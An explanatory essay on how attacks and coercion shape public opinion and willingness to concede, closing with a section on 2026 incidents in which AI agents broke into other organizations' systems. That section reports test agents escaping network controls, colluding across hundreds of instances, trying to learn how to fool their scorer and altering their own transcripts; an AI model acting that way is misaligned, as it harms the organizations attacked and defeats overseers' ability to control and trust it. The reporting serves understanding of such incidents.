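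The attack also changed what respondents believed about China's intentions and military strength, so this comparison can't separate the effect of honour from the effect of those beliefs. Dafoe and his co-authors therefore wrote a second pair of stories in which it was a matter of luck whether anyone died. In both, the planes fly dangerously close together. In one they almost collide, and in the other they collide and the American pilot is killed.

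Respondents' beliefs about Chinese intentions and capabilities were much the same in both versions, but those who read about the collision preferred more escalation (p ≈ 0.002) and would tolerate higher economic costs (p ≈ 0.04). In a further version, the pilot died when his plane crashed in a storm on a routine patrol, and respondents became no more resolved on any of the four measures. If people had only wanted to redeem a loss, the storm should have had the same effect as the collision.

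So a target can become more resolved without thinking any worse of the attacker's aims. When Dafoe and his co-authors asked respondents what had mattered to them, the most common concern was avoiding a conflict that would cost lives. Both the attack and the collision weakened that concern and made people care much more about punishing China and honouring the dead pilot. Concern for America's reputation also seemed to grow, but the evidence for that was weaker.

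The collision scenario also resembles the test of two identical bombs, one of which fails because of a faulty wire. People who read about the dead pilot did not think worse of China's intentions, as they should have if people simply infer an actor's aims from the damage. This is only limited evidence against correspondent inference as Abrahms uses it, because the theory says that observers draw no conclusion about aims from effects they think nobody intended. The Chinese pilot meant to fly close, but nothing in the story suggests that he meant to collide, whereas a bomber means to kill whether or not the bomb works.

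The dead American in these stories was also serving in the armed forces. Abrahms expects targets to be more willing to concede after attacks on soldiers than after attacks on civilians, but respondents who read about a dead pilot wanted to escalate. The experiment did not test civilian deaths, which might have provoked a stronger reaction.

Experiments on cyberattacks are another way to separate the effect of deaths from that of other damage. Ryan Shandler and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel television reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Only the reports in which people died produced strong support for military retaliation, and anger explained the link better than anxiety or a sense of threat did. The experiment adds to the evidence that anger hardens people, but it is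 weak evidence about perceived aims because it measured support for retaliation and included no deal with the attackers. An AI system's first hostile acts might well resemble these attacks, in which case people's reaction could depend heavily on whether anyone died.

Provocation could also make a threat more believable. *Provocation, Bargaining, and War* (Cho, Haynes and Yoder, 2024) presents a formal model in which a challenger's signals anger the target and increase its resolve, and a signal can be more credible because it provokes. A plausible reason is that a bluffing challenger would not want to make its opponent angrier and less willing to concede. In the condition for complying, c < (t − a)P, the act raises t, the chance that refusal brings punishment, but it also raises c, what the target loses by conceding. An attacker could therefore fail to win a concession even if its promise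 remained just as believable.

### Power and a record of restraint

Cebul and colleagues ran an experiment without violence, varying two other things that might affect trust. In March 2018 they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to imagine advising the president in a crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognize its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's president says he looks forward to peaceful relations once the dispute is settled, but threatens "more active measures" if the Americans refuse. Advisers explain that this means harassing American patrols, and possibly fighting them, until they leave the waters near China.

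The experiment randomly assigned respondents to read that either American or Chinese forces were superior in the area. It also randomly varied what they read about a fictional 2020 agreement in which China and Vietnam had divided another disputed group of islands. In one version China had kept to the agreement ever since, and in the other it had pressed Vietnam to renegotiate.

Respondents then chose one of four options, from accepting the demand to rejecting it even if more than 100 Americans died. They also rated, on a five-point scale, how likely China was to contest the American military presence if the United States refused, and how likely it was to do so later if the United States gave in. These two ratings correspond closely to t and a.

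The following averages come from the simplest statistical models in the Cebul and colleagues appendix and are on a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 4 (very likely). Low values in the original scores mean distrust of China, so the last column reverses them, assuming that both questions used the same 0 to 4 scale.

| What respondents read | Expected pressure if the US refuses | Expected pressure if the US concedes |
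|---|---|---|
| American forces are superior | 1.78 | 2.01 |
| Chinese forces are superior | 2.18 | 2.19 |
| China pressed Vietnam to renegotiate | 1.99 | 2.28 |
| China kept its agreement with Vietnam | 1.98 | 1.94 |

Chinese superiority made respondents think China was more likely to carry out its threat and more likely to break its promise, as Cebul and colleagues had predicted before they collected the data. The effect on the threat was about twice as large. After they corrected for running several tests, the evidence that power reduces trust was borderline in the simplest model and stronger when they controlled for respondents' backgrounds. A record of restraint made the promise more believable without changing how believable the threat was, as their theory had also predicted.

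These effects are modest. China's record accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in how much respondents trusted its promise. The researchers estimate that a good record made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist, which is a fair amount given that the description of that record was only a couple of sentences about Vietnam.

Respondents expected about as much pressure after a concession as after a refusal, and noticeably more when China had a poor record, so on the compliance condition they had little reason to concede. The two questions are not exactly comparable, because "at a later date" gives China unlimited time to break its promise. Still, the averages suggest that many Americans distrusted China's assurance in a story where it had not yet hurt any Americans.

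The result for past restraint is evidence against explanations that rely only on the harm from conceding, such as setting a bad precedent or looking weak to voters. The islands, the demand and the audience were the same in both versions, so that harm should have been about the same. But changing only the evidence about China's promises changed how many concessions people would make. Cebul and colleagues also estimated that part of the effect came through trust in the assurance. That estimate assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both trust and willingness to resist. The assumption could fail if, for example, people think a country that bullies Vietnam deserves resistance whatever it would do after a concession.

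The experiment shows that people can distrust a coercer for ordinary strategic reasons, even when the coercer has used no extreme means. It does not show that violence works through the same reasoning, so it does not settle the dispute with Abrahms.

Greater Chinese power made respondents more willing to concede overall, because it raised the credibility of the threat more than it lowered the credibility of the promise. But the median respondent thought it only "as likely as not" that China would carry out its threat, so fear could still grow considerably. The experiment did not include a coercer whose threat was already certain, as an armed group's may be after several bombings.

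### When the group keeps its promise

If distrust were the only obstacle, people should welcome a concession that did end the violence. Matthew Gottfried, who later worked with Abrahms on the study of hostage-takings, tested this in *The Domestic Politics of Coercive Terrorism* (2013). This conference draft reports experiments on 1,000 Lebanese adults, interviewed in person in 2011, and 2,794 Americans, who answered online in 2012.

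Every respondent read that a car bomb had killed ten people in their own country. The group responsible, which might have links to al-Qaeda, demanded the release of one of its leaders and threatened more attacks. Gottfried independently varied whether the government freed the prisoner, whether the group stopped or carried out nine more attacks, killing a hundred people in a year, and whether the political opposition praised or criticized how the prime minister or president handled the crisis. He then asked whether respondents approved of what their prime minister or president had done. He kept the words "terrorism" and "concession" out of the survey to avoid biasing the answers.

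| What the leader did, and what followed | Approval in Lebanon (per cent) | Approval in the US (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, and the attacks stopped | 78.5 | 82.1 |
| Refused, and nine more attacks followed | 64.3 | 68.8 |
| Conceded, and the attacks stopped | 33.3 | 33.8 |
| Conceded, and nine more attacks followed | 13.5 | 20.9 |

A leader who freed the prisoner and got peace had about half the approval of one who refused and then saw a hundred people die. In the third row the group kept its promise, so distrust of the promise cannot explain most of the disapproval. A broken promise also added little to the disapproval. Further attacks lowered an American president's approval by about 13 points whether he had refused or conceded. In Lebanon they lowered a prime minister's approval by 14 points after a refusal and 20 after a concession, a six-point difference that might be due to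 chance.

Gottfried concludes that even a group that could bind itself to a ceasefire would usually get nothing, because conceding does a democratic leader so much political damage. In the condition for complying, c is too high for the leader whatever the value of a. He estimates that attacks would have to be about three times as intense in Lebanon, and four times in the United States, before refusing damaged a leader more than conceding. The estimate assumes that every attack does the same political damage. If later attacks did less, many more would be needed.

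Two features of the design limit the conclusions about perceived aims. Every respondent read about the car bomb, so nobody judged a politician who freed the same prisoner without an attack. Voters may dislike releasing militants even then, and the experiment cannot show how much of their disapproval came from the violence. The mention of al-Qaeda may also have persuaded respondents that the group was maximalist before they read its demand. They might then have disapproved of a concession that had brought a year of peace because they expected the group to use its freed leader to attack again.

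The opposition's reaction clearly affected the leader's approval, which bears on how far leaders shape the public's response to an attack. Averaged over all the outcomes, opposition praise added 10 points to a Lebanese prime minister's approval and 4 points to an American president's. The effect was larger when the leader had conceded and the attacks had stopped, with praise raising approval from 24 to 43 per cent in Lebanon and from 27 to 39 per cent in the United States. Praising a concession raised opposition politicians' own approval from 31 to 39 per cent in the United States but lowered it from 55 to 36 per cent in Lebanon, so their incentives to offer praise differed.

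Gottfried compares this with Israel's exchange of more than 1,000 Palestinian prisoners in 2011 for Gilad Shalit, a soldier whom Hamas had held in Gaza since 2006. Most leading Israeli politicians of the left and right supported the exchange, and in a poll 79 per cent of Israelis approved of it and 15 per cent did not. Israelis were conceding to a group that many of them thought wanted to destroy their country. Political unity probably helped, and the kind of bargain may have helped too. An exchange of prisoners needs little trust because each side can see what it is getting, whereas a promise to stop bombing takes years to prove. The hostages in Abrahms's harsher story were dead, so the group could no longer offer such an exchange.

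Fear of looking weak also matters outside democracies. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied Chinese opinion with two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment. They argue that denouncing a foreign provocation, even an old or exaggerated one, does more than rally the public. It also increases disapproval if the leader then fails to act toughly. A government that describes an attack as an attempt to destroy the country may therefore find it harder to settle afterwards.

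### From respondents to governments

All these experiments describe an imaginary crisis, so participants face no consequences for refusing. Someone who tells an interviewer to reject a demand even if a hundred people would die does not expect to lose a relative. This probably makes refusal more attractive than it would be in a real campaign. But reading a paragraph arouses less anger and grief than a real bombing, and those feelings could harden people further. It is hard to say which error is larger, so the size of the effects is less reliable than their direction. Gottfried tried to make his stories more realistic by basing the threat on a real group's statement and showing everyone a photograph of an actual attack.

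Respondents might also guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, but this seems to be a minor problem. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants. Telling some of them what the researchers were trying to show did not change the results.

Governments decide whether to concede, and officials may reason differently from the public. Research on political elites suggests that they are more patient than the average citizen and better at anticipating an opponent's later moves. Cebul and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis on the 296 respondents who were over 40 and had a college degree. In this group, a record of restraint reduced willingness to resist about 1.5 times as much as in the full sample, and Chinese superiority no longer had a clear effect on it. These estimates are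 less precise because the group is smaller, and its members are an imperfect substitute for senior officials. But if officials do think harder about the next demand, the public's answers may understate how much distrust contributes to a real refusal. Officials who are willing to concede would still have to consider voters like those in Gottfried's experiment.

The reliance on American samples is less of a problem for the finding about concessions, because Lebanese respondents, who had lived through a civil war that killed more than 150,000 people, punished concessions about as heavily as Americans did. But the finding that killing makes people think an unchanged demand hides extreme aims rests on Abrahms's American respondents. Later experiments did not repeat his comparison, because Gottfried described the same initial bombing to every respondent, and Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang used scenarios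 about states and military pilots.

A campaign lasting years could also affect people differently from a single attack. Dafoe and colleagues describe a long line of research finding that Americans' support for a war falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of casualties, so it drops about as much when deaths rise from 10 to 100 as when they rise from 100 to 1,000. Deaths may therefore strengthen people's resolve when they seem like an insult to be answered, but weaken it when they seem like a result of pursuing a policy. An experiment that measures reactions to one death would probably detect only the first effect. Of these researchers, only Gottfried included a campaign in his story, and his respondents read about a year of attacks in one sitting.

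None of these experiments tests Abrahms's main prediction, that people respond differently to attacks on civilians and attacks on soldiers when the demand and the damage are the same. A fairly simple test would be to tell some respondents that a group with a territorial demand had killed twenty soldiers, and others that it had killed twenty shoppers. Researchers could then ask what the group wants, whether it would stop if the government gave way, and whether the government should give way, with and without a guarantee that the violence would end. To reliably detect a gap of ten percentage points, they would need about 400 people in each group, fewer than Gottfried interviewed in Lebanon.

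## Public opinion before and after attacks

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester. The British Election Study, a long-running academic survey, was questioning voters online from 5 May to 7 June. Those who answered before the bombing did not know it was coming, so researchers can compare their answers with those given afterwards. Unlike participants in a survey experiment, the later respondents had just experienced a real attack.

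Comparing people surveyed before an attack with people surveyed after it is fair only if the two groups are similar and nothing else that affects their answers was changing at the same time. The groups may differ because some kinds of people are harder to reach and tend to answer late.

The Manchester case fails the second test, because Britain was in the middle of an election campaign and the prime minister, Theresa May, was steadily losing support. If a leader's approval is falling by half a point a day and an attack has no effect on it, researchers who compare the 15 days before the attack with the 15 days after it will still find a drop of 8 points, because the two sets of interviews are on average 16 days apart. They may attribute the drop to the attack.

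In 2022, Holman, Merolla and Zechmeister reported such a drop in May's ratings and suggested that terrorism hurts women leaders where it would help men. Horiuchi and Johnson (2026), in *Reassessing Gendered Reactions to Terrorist Attacks*, reanalysed the same data and found that the drop disappeared once they allowed for the steady decline in her ratings. They also tested false dates for the bombing, up to ten days before or after the real one. Without this correction, May's ratings seemed to drop after the false dates too. The Gallup World Poll, which was surveying Britain in the same weeks, shows no change in her approval after the bombing.

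### The average reaction

Godefroidt, in *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens’ Political Attitudes*, combined 326 studies from 1985 to 2020, covering more than 400,000 people in about 30 countries. She converted their results into correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Terrorism correlated with hostility to outgroups such as Muslims and immigrants (0.126), conservative attitudes (0.131), and rallying around the nation and its leaders (0.090).

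These effects are small. Godefroidt illustrates the first two with a scale on which people rate their feelings from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Terrorism would lower a rating of 50 for illegal immigrants to about 43 and raise a rating of 50 for the Republican Party to about 57. Terrorism accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in rallying, a share calculated by squaring the correlation between the two.

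Her category of conservative attitudes includes support for tighter security, authoritarian leaders, and military rather than diplomatic responses to terrorism. Support for military responses comes closest to hardening, but she did not estimate people's willingness to grant an attacker's demand.

The averages for hostility and rallying also differ between countries:

| Correlation with terrorism | United States | Israel | Other countries |
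|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility to outgroups | 0.164 | 0.160 | 0.084 |
| Rallying | 0.155 | 0.004 | 0.053 |

After attacks, Israelis' feelings about other groups change as much as Americans' do, but Israelis show almost no sign of rallying. The effect on conservative attitudes did not differ significantly by country.

Islamist attacks had a correlation of 0.121 with hostility to outgroups, compared with 0.056 for other attacks. Hostility was greatest towards groups that people strongly associate with the attackers. Godefroidt suggests that people may be reacting less to violence as such than to violence by low-status outsiders, which politicians and journalists are more likely to call terrorism. If she is right, people judge attackers by more than the damage they do, contrary to the simplest version of Abrahms's argument. But only 2 per cent of her estimates concern far-right violence, so she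 had little to compare with the Islamist attacks.

Cross-sectional studies, which measure everything at one time, find larger effects because they also pick up attitudes people held before an attack. Many ask people how much they fear terrorism and how they feel about immigrants, then correlate the answers. Someone who already disliked Muslims may well be more afraid of Islamist terrorism, so the answers would be correlated even if no attack had changed anyone's mind. For hostility to outgroups, the average effect was 0.167 in correlational studies but about 0.09 in experiments and before-and-after comparisons. For exposure to particular acts of violence, the correlation was 0.044, which could be due to chance.

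### When people rally around their leaders

On 10 September 2001, 51 per cent of Americans approved of President George W. Bush. Nägel, Nivette and Czymara report in *Terrorist attacks rarely increase trust in political leaders* that his approval rose to 85 per cent on 15 September and 90 per cent a week later, the highest recorded for any American president.

The September 2001 attacks have shaped much of what researchers believe about rallying. The average correlation between terrorism and rallying is 0.224 in studies that refer to those attacks and 0.061 in the others. Godefroidt found that this difference explained 32 per cent of the variation between papers. Rallying was the only one of her three outcomes for which she found much sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to leave null results unpublished. In *Terrorism and public opinion*, Randahl found that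 attacks with American victims had no general short-term effect on the president's popularity once he excluded September 2001.

*Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust?* (Nägel, Nivette and Czymara, 2024) tests whether Europeans rally after attacks. It uses the European Social Survey, which interviews people across the continent every two years and asks them to rate their trust in institutions from 0 to 10. The study covers every jihadist attack that killed at least one civilian in a participating country while interviews were under way there. There were eight, two each in France, Israel and Russia and one each in Germany and the Netherlands. Including them all, whatever the result, avoids the bias that arises when researchers publish only the cases with striking findings.

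Averaged over the eight attacks, trust in the police, the courts, politicians and parliament did not change significantly. The largest average rise, in trust in parliament, was about a seventh of a point on the 10-point scale. Eight cases are too few to rule out a small general effect, but responses clearly differed between attacks. After gunmen killed the staff of the satirical magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris in January 2015, French people's trust rose in almost every institution. After the murder of the Dutch film-maker Theo van Gogh in 2004, only trust in parliament rose. After the bombing of a Moscow airport in January 2011, Russians trusted the police and the courts less, perhaps because the attack was linked to failures and corruption in the security services.

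Peri, Rees and Smith (2022), in *Terrorism and Political Attitudes*, used the same survey and reached a more positive conclusion. They found that people in the attacked region tended to express more trust in parliament and more satisfaction with the government, and that especially prominent attacks could produce a rally across the whole country. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Nägel and colleagues point out that the paper covered trust in parliament, the one institution in which trust rose consistently after van Gogh's murder, but left out most other institutions.

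Both groups of researchers could accept that a few shocking attacks cause rallies and most do not. How much an attack shocks people seems to depend on more than the death toll. The Charlie Hebdo attack killed 12 people and led to a worldwide solidarity movement, while a 2003 suicide bombing in Tel Aviv killed 22 and had no measurable effect on trust. The sociologist Yuval Feinstein found that rallies occurred in the United States only when politicians and journalists presented the government's response as a struggle for the nation's honour.

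Attacks in Africa have had even less effect on support for leaders. Horiuchi and Johnson found ten attacks, in Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Chad, Niger and Tanzania, that killed at least 14 people each and happened while Gallup was interviewing there. Analysing these together with the Manchester bombing, they found no significant change in approval of the country's leadership between the three, five or seven days before an attack and the same number of days after it. Such short windows contain few interviews, so they could have missed a small rally, but not one as large as Bush's.

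They offer several reasons why people in these countries might not rally. Most of the ten attacks were in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara, which now has more than half of the world's deaths from terrorism, so one more attack may seem less remarkable. The attackers and their victims often share a religion, so there is less of an outside group to unite against. Some of the governments are also authoritarian, whereas the idea of rallying comes from studies of democracies.

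A leader can gain support while a nation becomes less united. Harding and Nwokolo studied Nigerian opinion around two Boko Haram attacks in December 2014. They found that people trusted the president more afterwards, but their attachment to Nigeria weakened relative to their attachment to their own ethnic group.

### Repeated attacks and the passing of time

More recent studies report smaller effects of attacks on public opinion, but this decline disappeared when researchers extended Godefroidt's data on Western democracies to early 2023 and accounted for the kind of study and the country. Before 2005, 63 per cent of the studies were about the United States, many of them about the September 2001 attacks, compared with 22 per cent afterwards. Effects were also no smaller in countries that had suffered more attacks. These results count against the suggestion, made by several researchers, that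 Western publics are becoming used to Islamist attacks and so react less to each new one.

Two attacks in London allow a closer comparison. In June 2017 three men drove a van into people on London Bridge and then stabbed others nearby, killing eight. In November 2019 a man stabbed two people to death in the same area. Both attacks happened during election campaigns, while tens of thousands of people were using a website that compared their opinions with the parties' policies.

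In the first three days after the 2017 attack, support for tough security measures rose by 0.15 to 0.20 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers differ). After the smaller attack in 2019, it rose by 0.12 to 0.13. People's sense of being English rose by up to 0.10 in 2017 and 0.09 in 2019. The website's users volunteered to take part and were younger and better educated than average, but the two groups were similar enough to compare. There was little sign that Londoners and other Britons had grown used to terrorism by 2019, after at least six Islamist attacks in about four years.

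Effects of this kind lasted at least two weeks, up to election day, when the data end. The British Election Study followed opinion for longer, asking about 1,300 people every month from 2004 to 2014 whether the risk of terrorism was getting better or worse and how they felt about it. In the first days after three major attacks, the share who thought the risk was getting worse rose from about 52 per cent to more than 75 per cent. Anger and disgust increased more than other feelings during the first month.

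The July 2005 bombings in London, which killed 52 people, still affected survey answers four months later. After the attack on Glasgow airport in 2007 and the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby in 2013, fear and anger had largely returned to their earlier levels after a month. Large attacks therefore probably have longer effects than small ones, although three attacks are a small sample.

The monthly answers also allow a rough comparison between successful and failed attacks. British people learned of three failed plots against aircraft between 2006 and 2010. In the first week after the news, the share who thought the risk was getting worse rose about 60 per cent as much as it did after the deadly attacks, and over the rest of the month it rose about a quarter as much. Anger rose a quarter to a half as much.

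Successful plots provoked more anger than failed ones. Most of the difference seems to come from the harm done, because anger based only on the attackers' intentions should have been similar in both cases. However, the surveys did not ask what people thought the plotters wanted, so the answers do not show whether people also thought worse of an attacker's aims when the attack succeeded.

### Israeli votes and Israeli concessions

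A rally can end within weeks, but attacks may still affect which government has the power to make concessions. Berrebi and Klor's *Are Voters Sensitive to Terrorism?* (2008) compared Israeli towns that suffered an attack in the three months before an election with towns that did not. An attack raised the right's share of the combined vote for the right and left blocs in that town by 1.35 percentage points, enough to put the right 2.7 points ahead in an evenly split town. Berrebi and Klor argue that such shifts matter because Israel has had many attacks and its electorate is closely divided.

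Anna Getmansky and Thomas Zeitzoff's *Terrorism and Voting* (2014) studies how the threat of rocket attacks affected Israeli elections. During the 2000s, Palestinian groups in Gaza acquired longer-range rockets, which brought new Israeli towns within reach between elections. Right-wing parties' vote share was 2 to 6 percentage points higher in towns within range. A town's distance from Gaza doesn't depend on how its people vote, so this is fairly strong evidence that the rockets caused the difference. It also suggests that the threat of attack can change how people vote even if they haven't been attacked themselves.

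Abrahms's argument predicts this shift if a vote for the right is a vote against concessions. But in *Does Terrorism Work?*, Gould and Klor (2010) compared attacks and opinion in different parts of Israel between 1988 and 2006, and found that attacks made Israelis in the areas attacked more willing to give up territory to the Palestinians. The effect was stronger among groups that traditionally support the right. An earlier version of the paper also reported that attacks made people more willing to accept a Palestinian state and less likely to describe themselves as right-wing.

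Israelis in the same areas were also voting increasingly for right-wing parties, consistent with the other two studies. Gould and Klor's explanation is that right-wing parties moved to the left in response to terrorism, so a voter could switch to the right and still support a more generous policy than the left had offered ten years before. Ariel Sharon, who led the right-wing Likud party to victory in 2001 and 2003 during the second Palestinian uprising, withdrew Israel's settlers and soldiers from Gaza in 2005. Voting for a hawkish leader is a poor measure of hardening because it does not always mean refusing to concede.

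This result seriously undermines the claim that attacks on civilians always make people less willing to concede. But attacks increased that willingness only up to a certain level of violence. Beyond that level, further attacks reduced it. This matches Kahn's hypothesis that armed groups do best at moderate levels of killing, and it could explain why some studies find that terrorism works while others find that it backfires.

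Because Gould and Klor compared places within Israel, their results also tell us less about the country as a whole. Suppose a wave of bombings makes people 5 points less willing to concede in towns that weren't bombed, but only 3 points less willing in towns that were, because people there want the violence to end. Comparing the two groups would make it look as if attacks raised willingness to concede by 2 points, even though it fell in both. This example is hypothetical, but people in other towns learn about major attacks mostly from the same news reports, so a national reaction is likely, and a study of local differences would miss most of it.

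Compared with people elsewhere, the Israelis closest to the violence became more willing to make concessions for peace, up to a point. In the condition for complying set out earlier, c < (t − a)P, nearby attacks might make the punishment P seem larger to the people who live there, even if they trust the attackers no more than before.

### Ukraine under bombardment

The Israeli studies cover campaigns that killed dozens or hundreds of people a year. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022, Ukrainians have faced a war on their own territory and years of missile and drone attacks on their cities and power stations. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) has repeatedly polled them, asking them to choose between two statements. One is that Ukraine should give up none of its territory under any circumstances, even if the war lasts longer and threatens its independence.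 The other is that it may give up some territory to achieve peace as soon as possible and preserve its independence.

| Date | Give up no territory (per cent) | May give up some territory (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 82 | 10 |
| December 2022 | 85 | 8 |
| May 2023 | 84 | 10 |
| December 2023 | 74 | 19 |
| May 2024 | 55 | 32 |
| December 2024 | 51 | 38 |
| June 2025 | 52 | 38 |

For more than a year, bombardment did not weaken Ukrainians' opposition to concessions. Russia began attacking Ukraine's electricity grid in October 2022, and millions of people had long power cuts that winter, yet opposition was slightly higher in December than in May.

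Then it fell by 29 points between May 2023 and May 2024. Ukraine's counteroffensive in the summer of 2023 had failed to retake much land, and the American Congress delayed military aid for months, so Ukrainians had better reason to think that more fighting would win back little. Attacks on cities had not suddenly become much worse. This fits Pape's account of coercion by denial better than the idea that suffering wears a population down. The fall also came later than in American wars, where support drops fastest when the first casualties come in, and it came when Ukraine's prospects changed.

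People were also more willing to accept some concessions than others. In the June 2025 poll, 43 per cent were ready to accept Russian control of occupied land if Ukraine did not formally recognize it, but only 24 per cent would accept formal recognition, and 78 per cent opposed handing over land that Ukraine still held.

In January 2026, KIIS asked Ukrainians about giving up the rest of the Donbas, the eastern region that Russia claims, in return for security guarantees from the United States and Europe. About 40 per cent accepted and just over half refused. The two polls asked different questions, seven months apart, so the guarantees may not explain the whole difference. They plausibly explain part of it, because they would give Ukraine an assurance that does not depend on trusting Russia.

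In a KIIS poll in early 2025, about two-thirds of Ukrainians still believed that Russia wanted at least to destroy the Ukrainian nation or its state. By then 38 per cent were willing to give up territory, so some people must have held both views. As in the 2024 polls of Palestinians, believing that an enemy had the worst aims did not rule out accepting a settlement with it.

More Ukrainians want negotiations than would give up land to end the war. Gallup found that the share who wanted to fight until victory fell from 73 per cent in 2022 to 24 per cent in July 2025, while 69 per cent wanted to negotiate an end to the war as soon as possible. KIIS found in the same period that only about four in ten would give up any land to end the war.

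Trust in President Volodymyr Zelensky changed more sharply than attitudes to territorial concessions. According to KIIS, 27 per cent of Ukrainians trusted him in December 2021, 84 per cent a year later and 62 per cent in December 2023. Over the last of those years, trust in him fell by 22 points and opposition to concessions fell by 11. In early 2025, after Donald Trump called him a dictator and quarrelled with him on camera at the White House, trust in him rose by about ten points within weeks, but the share of Ukrainians willing to give up territory hardly changed. This rally, however, followed provocation by an ally.

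The Ukrainian case does not isolate the effect of the attacks on cities. Every Ukrainian knew about them, so there is no unaware group to compare with, and Russia was also seizing land and killing soldiers. The polls leave out people under Russian occupation and millions of refugees, whose views may differ. An attacker that sends an army to take the capital also gives people much better grounds for believing it has maximalist aims than a group that bombs a train.

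Ordinary terrorist attacks change public opinion so little in surveys that, by Godefroidt's calculation, researchers would need nearly a thousand respondents to have a good chance of detecting a rally of average size. The shocks that united whole countries, such as the September 2001 attacks and the invasion of Ukraine, were rare, far larger, and easy to blame on a clear enemy. Even after those shocks, support for leaders faded faster than opposition to concessions. Ukrainians' opposition to giving up land stayed steady for well over a year and then weakened as their hope of winning declined, although about half still opposed it after more than three years of war.

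## How people have reacted to harmful acts by AI systems

An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that uses tools such as a web browser to work through a task in many steps, most of which it chooses itself. In 2026, agents made by two leading American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into other organizations' computer systems. The damage was tiny compared with that of a train bombing, but people's reactions provide some evidence of what purpose they see in a machine's acts, whom they blame, whether they act together and how long the response lasts.

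### The break-ins of 2026

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well AI systems can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had reduced safeguards and got around the controls that separated them from the internet.

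*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The three did the work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on exercises that it meant each to do alone. Some of the exercises were accidentally impossible, and the agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. On 11 July some of them began breaking into Hugging Face's systems, and about 700 took part before Hugging Face shut them out two days later.

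At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured security tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026).

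None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone. The agents made no demands, so their targets had no concessions to refuse, and investigators did not find that the agents were trying to destroy anyone. The incidents can therefore provide evidence about the second step of Abrahms's argument, in which people infer an attacker's aims, but almost none about hardening.

### What the agents were after

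In July, most accounts said the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test. Fortune (2026) reported that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass. OpenAI denied any malicious intent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously.

A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. Many had already worked out which answer to submit, but they believed the automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how to fool the scorer. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so a mistaken belief led to much of the attack.

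In both accounts, the agents had a narrow aim, and an employee of the target offered one of the mildest interpretations. Abrahms would expect the people under attack to infer something much worse. Perhaps they didn't because the visible damage was slight. The investigators could also read the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked, in about 1,300 transcripts, and targets of human violence rarely get such evidence.

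That evidence has gaps. The agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although the changes the investigators could see were small. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope, could remove unpublished information, and had an obvious interest in a finding that its models were not hostile. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis, and the investigators stand by their conclusions. But the agreed scope did not include whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

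A narrow aim did not make the agents harmless, either. In their written reasoning, many recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help other agents. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for some hours before the attack began quickly took part.

Willison (2026) called the attack "accidental" in the title *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Jones and Davis's theory would lead us to expect that word from someone who draws no conclusion about the actor's aims. It fits OpenAI, which did not intend an attack on Hugging Face, better than it fits the agents, which took hundreds of coordinated steps towards one.

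Experiments suggest that people can see purpose in almost anything that moves as if it had one. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle. They asked 34 people only to describe it, and 33 described the shapes largely as living beings, often as characters who chased and fought one another. An AI agent that writes messages and recruits helpers gives observers far more reason to see purpose.

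People may judge a machine that causes harm differently from a person who does. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo and colleagues (2021) described the same events to different groups of Americans, attributing them to a person in one version and a machine in the other. Respondents tended to judge people by their intentions and machines by the outcome. This could make the death toll matter more when the attacker is an AI. But people can condemn a faulty machine as unacceptably dangerous without thinking that it wanted to cause harm, or that it has any aim at all.

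A national poll shows a similar separation between the harm people expect from AI and the aims they attribute to it. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) reports an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos survey in which 73 per cent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, while 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. At least 40 per cent therefore saw a high risk of hacking but not of extinction. The question was about risks in general, so it doesn't show what respondents thought the Hugging Face agents wanted.

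### Who took the blame

According to Willison, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July, in its first disclosure of the incident (2026).

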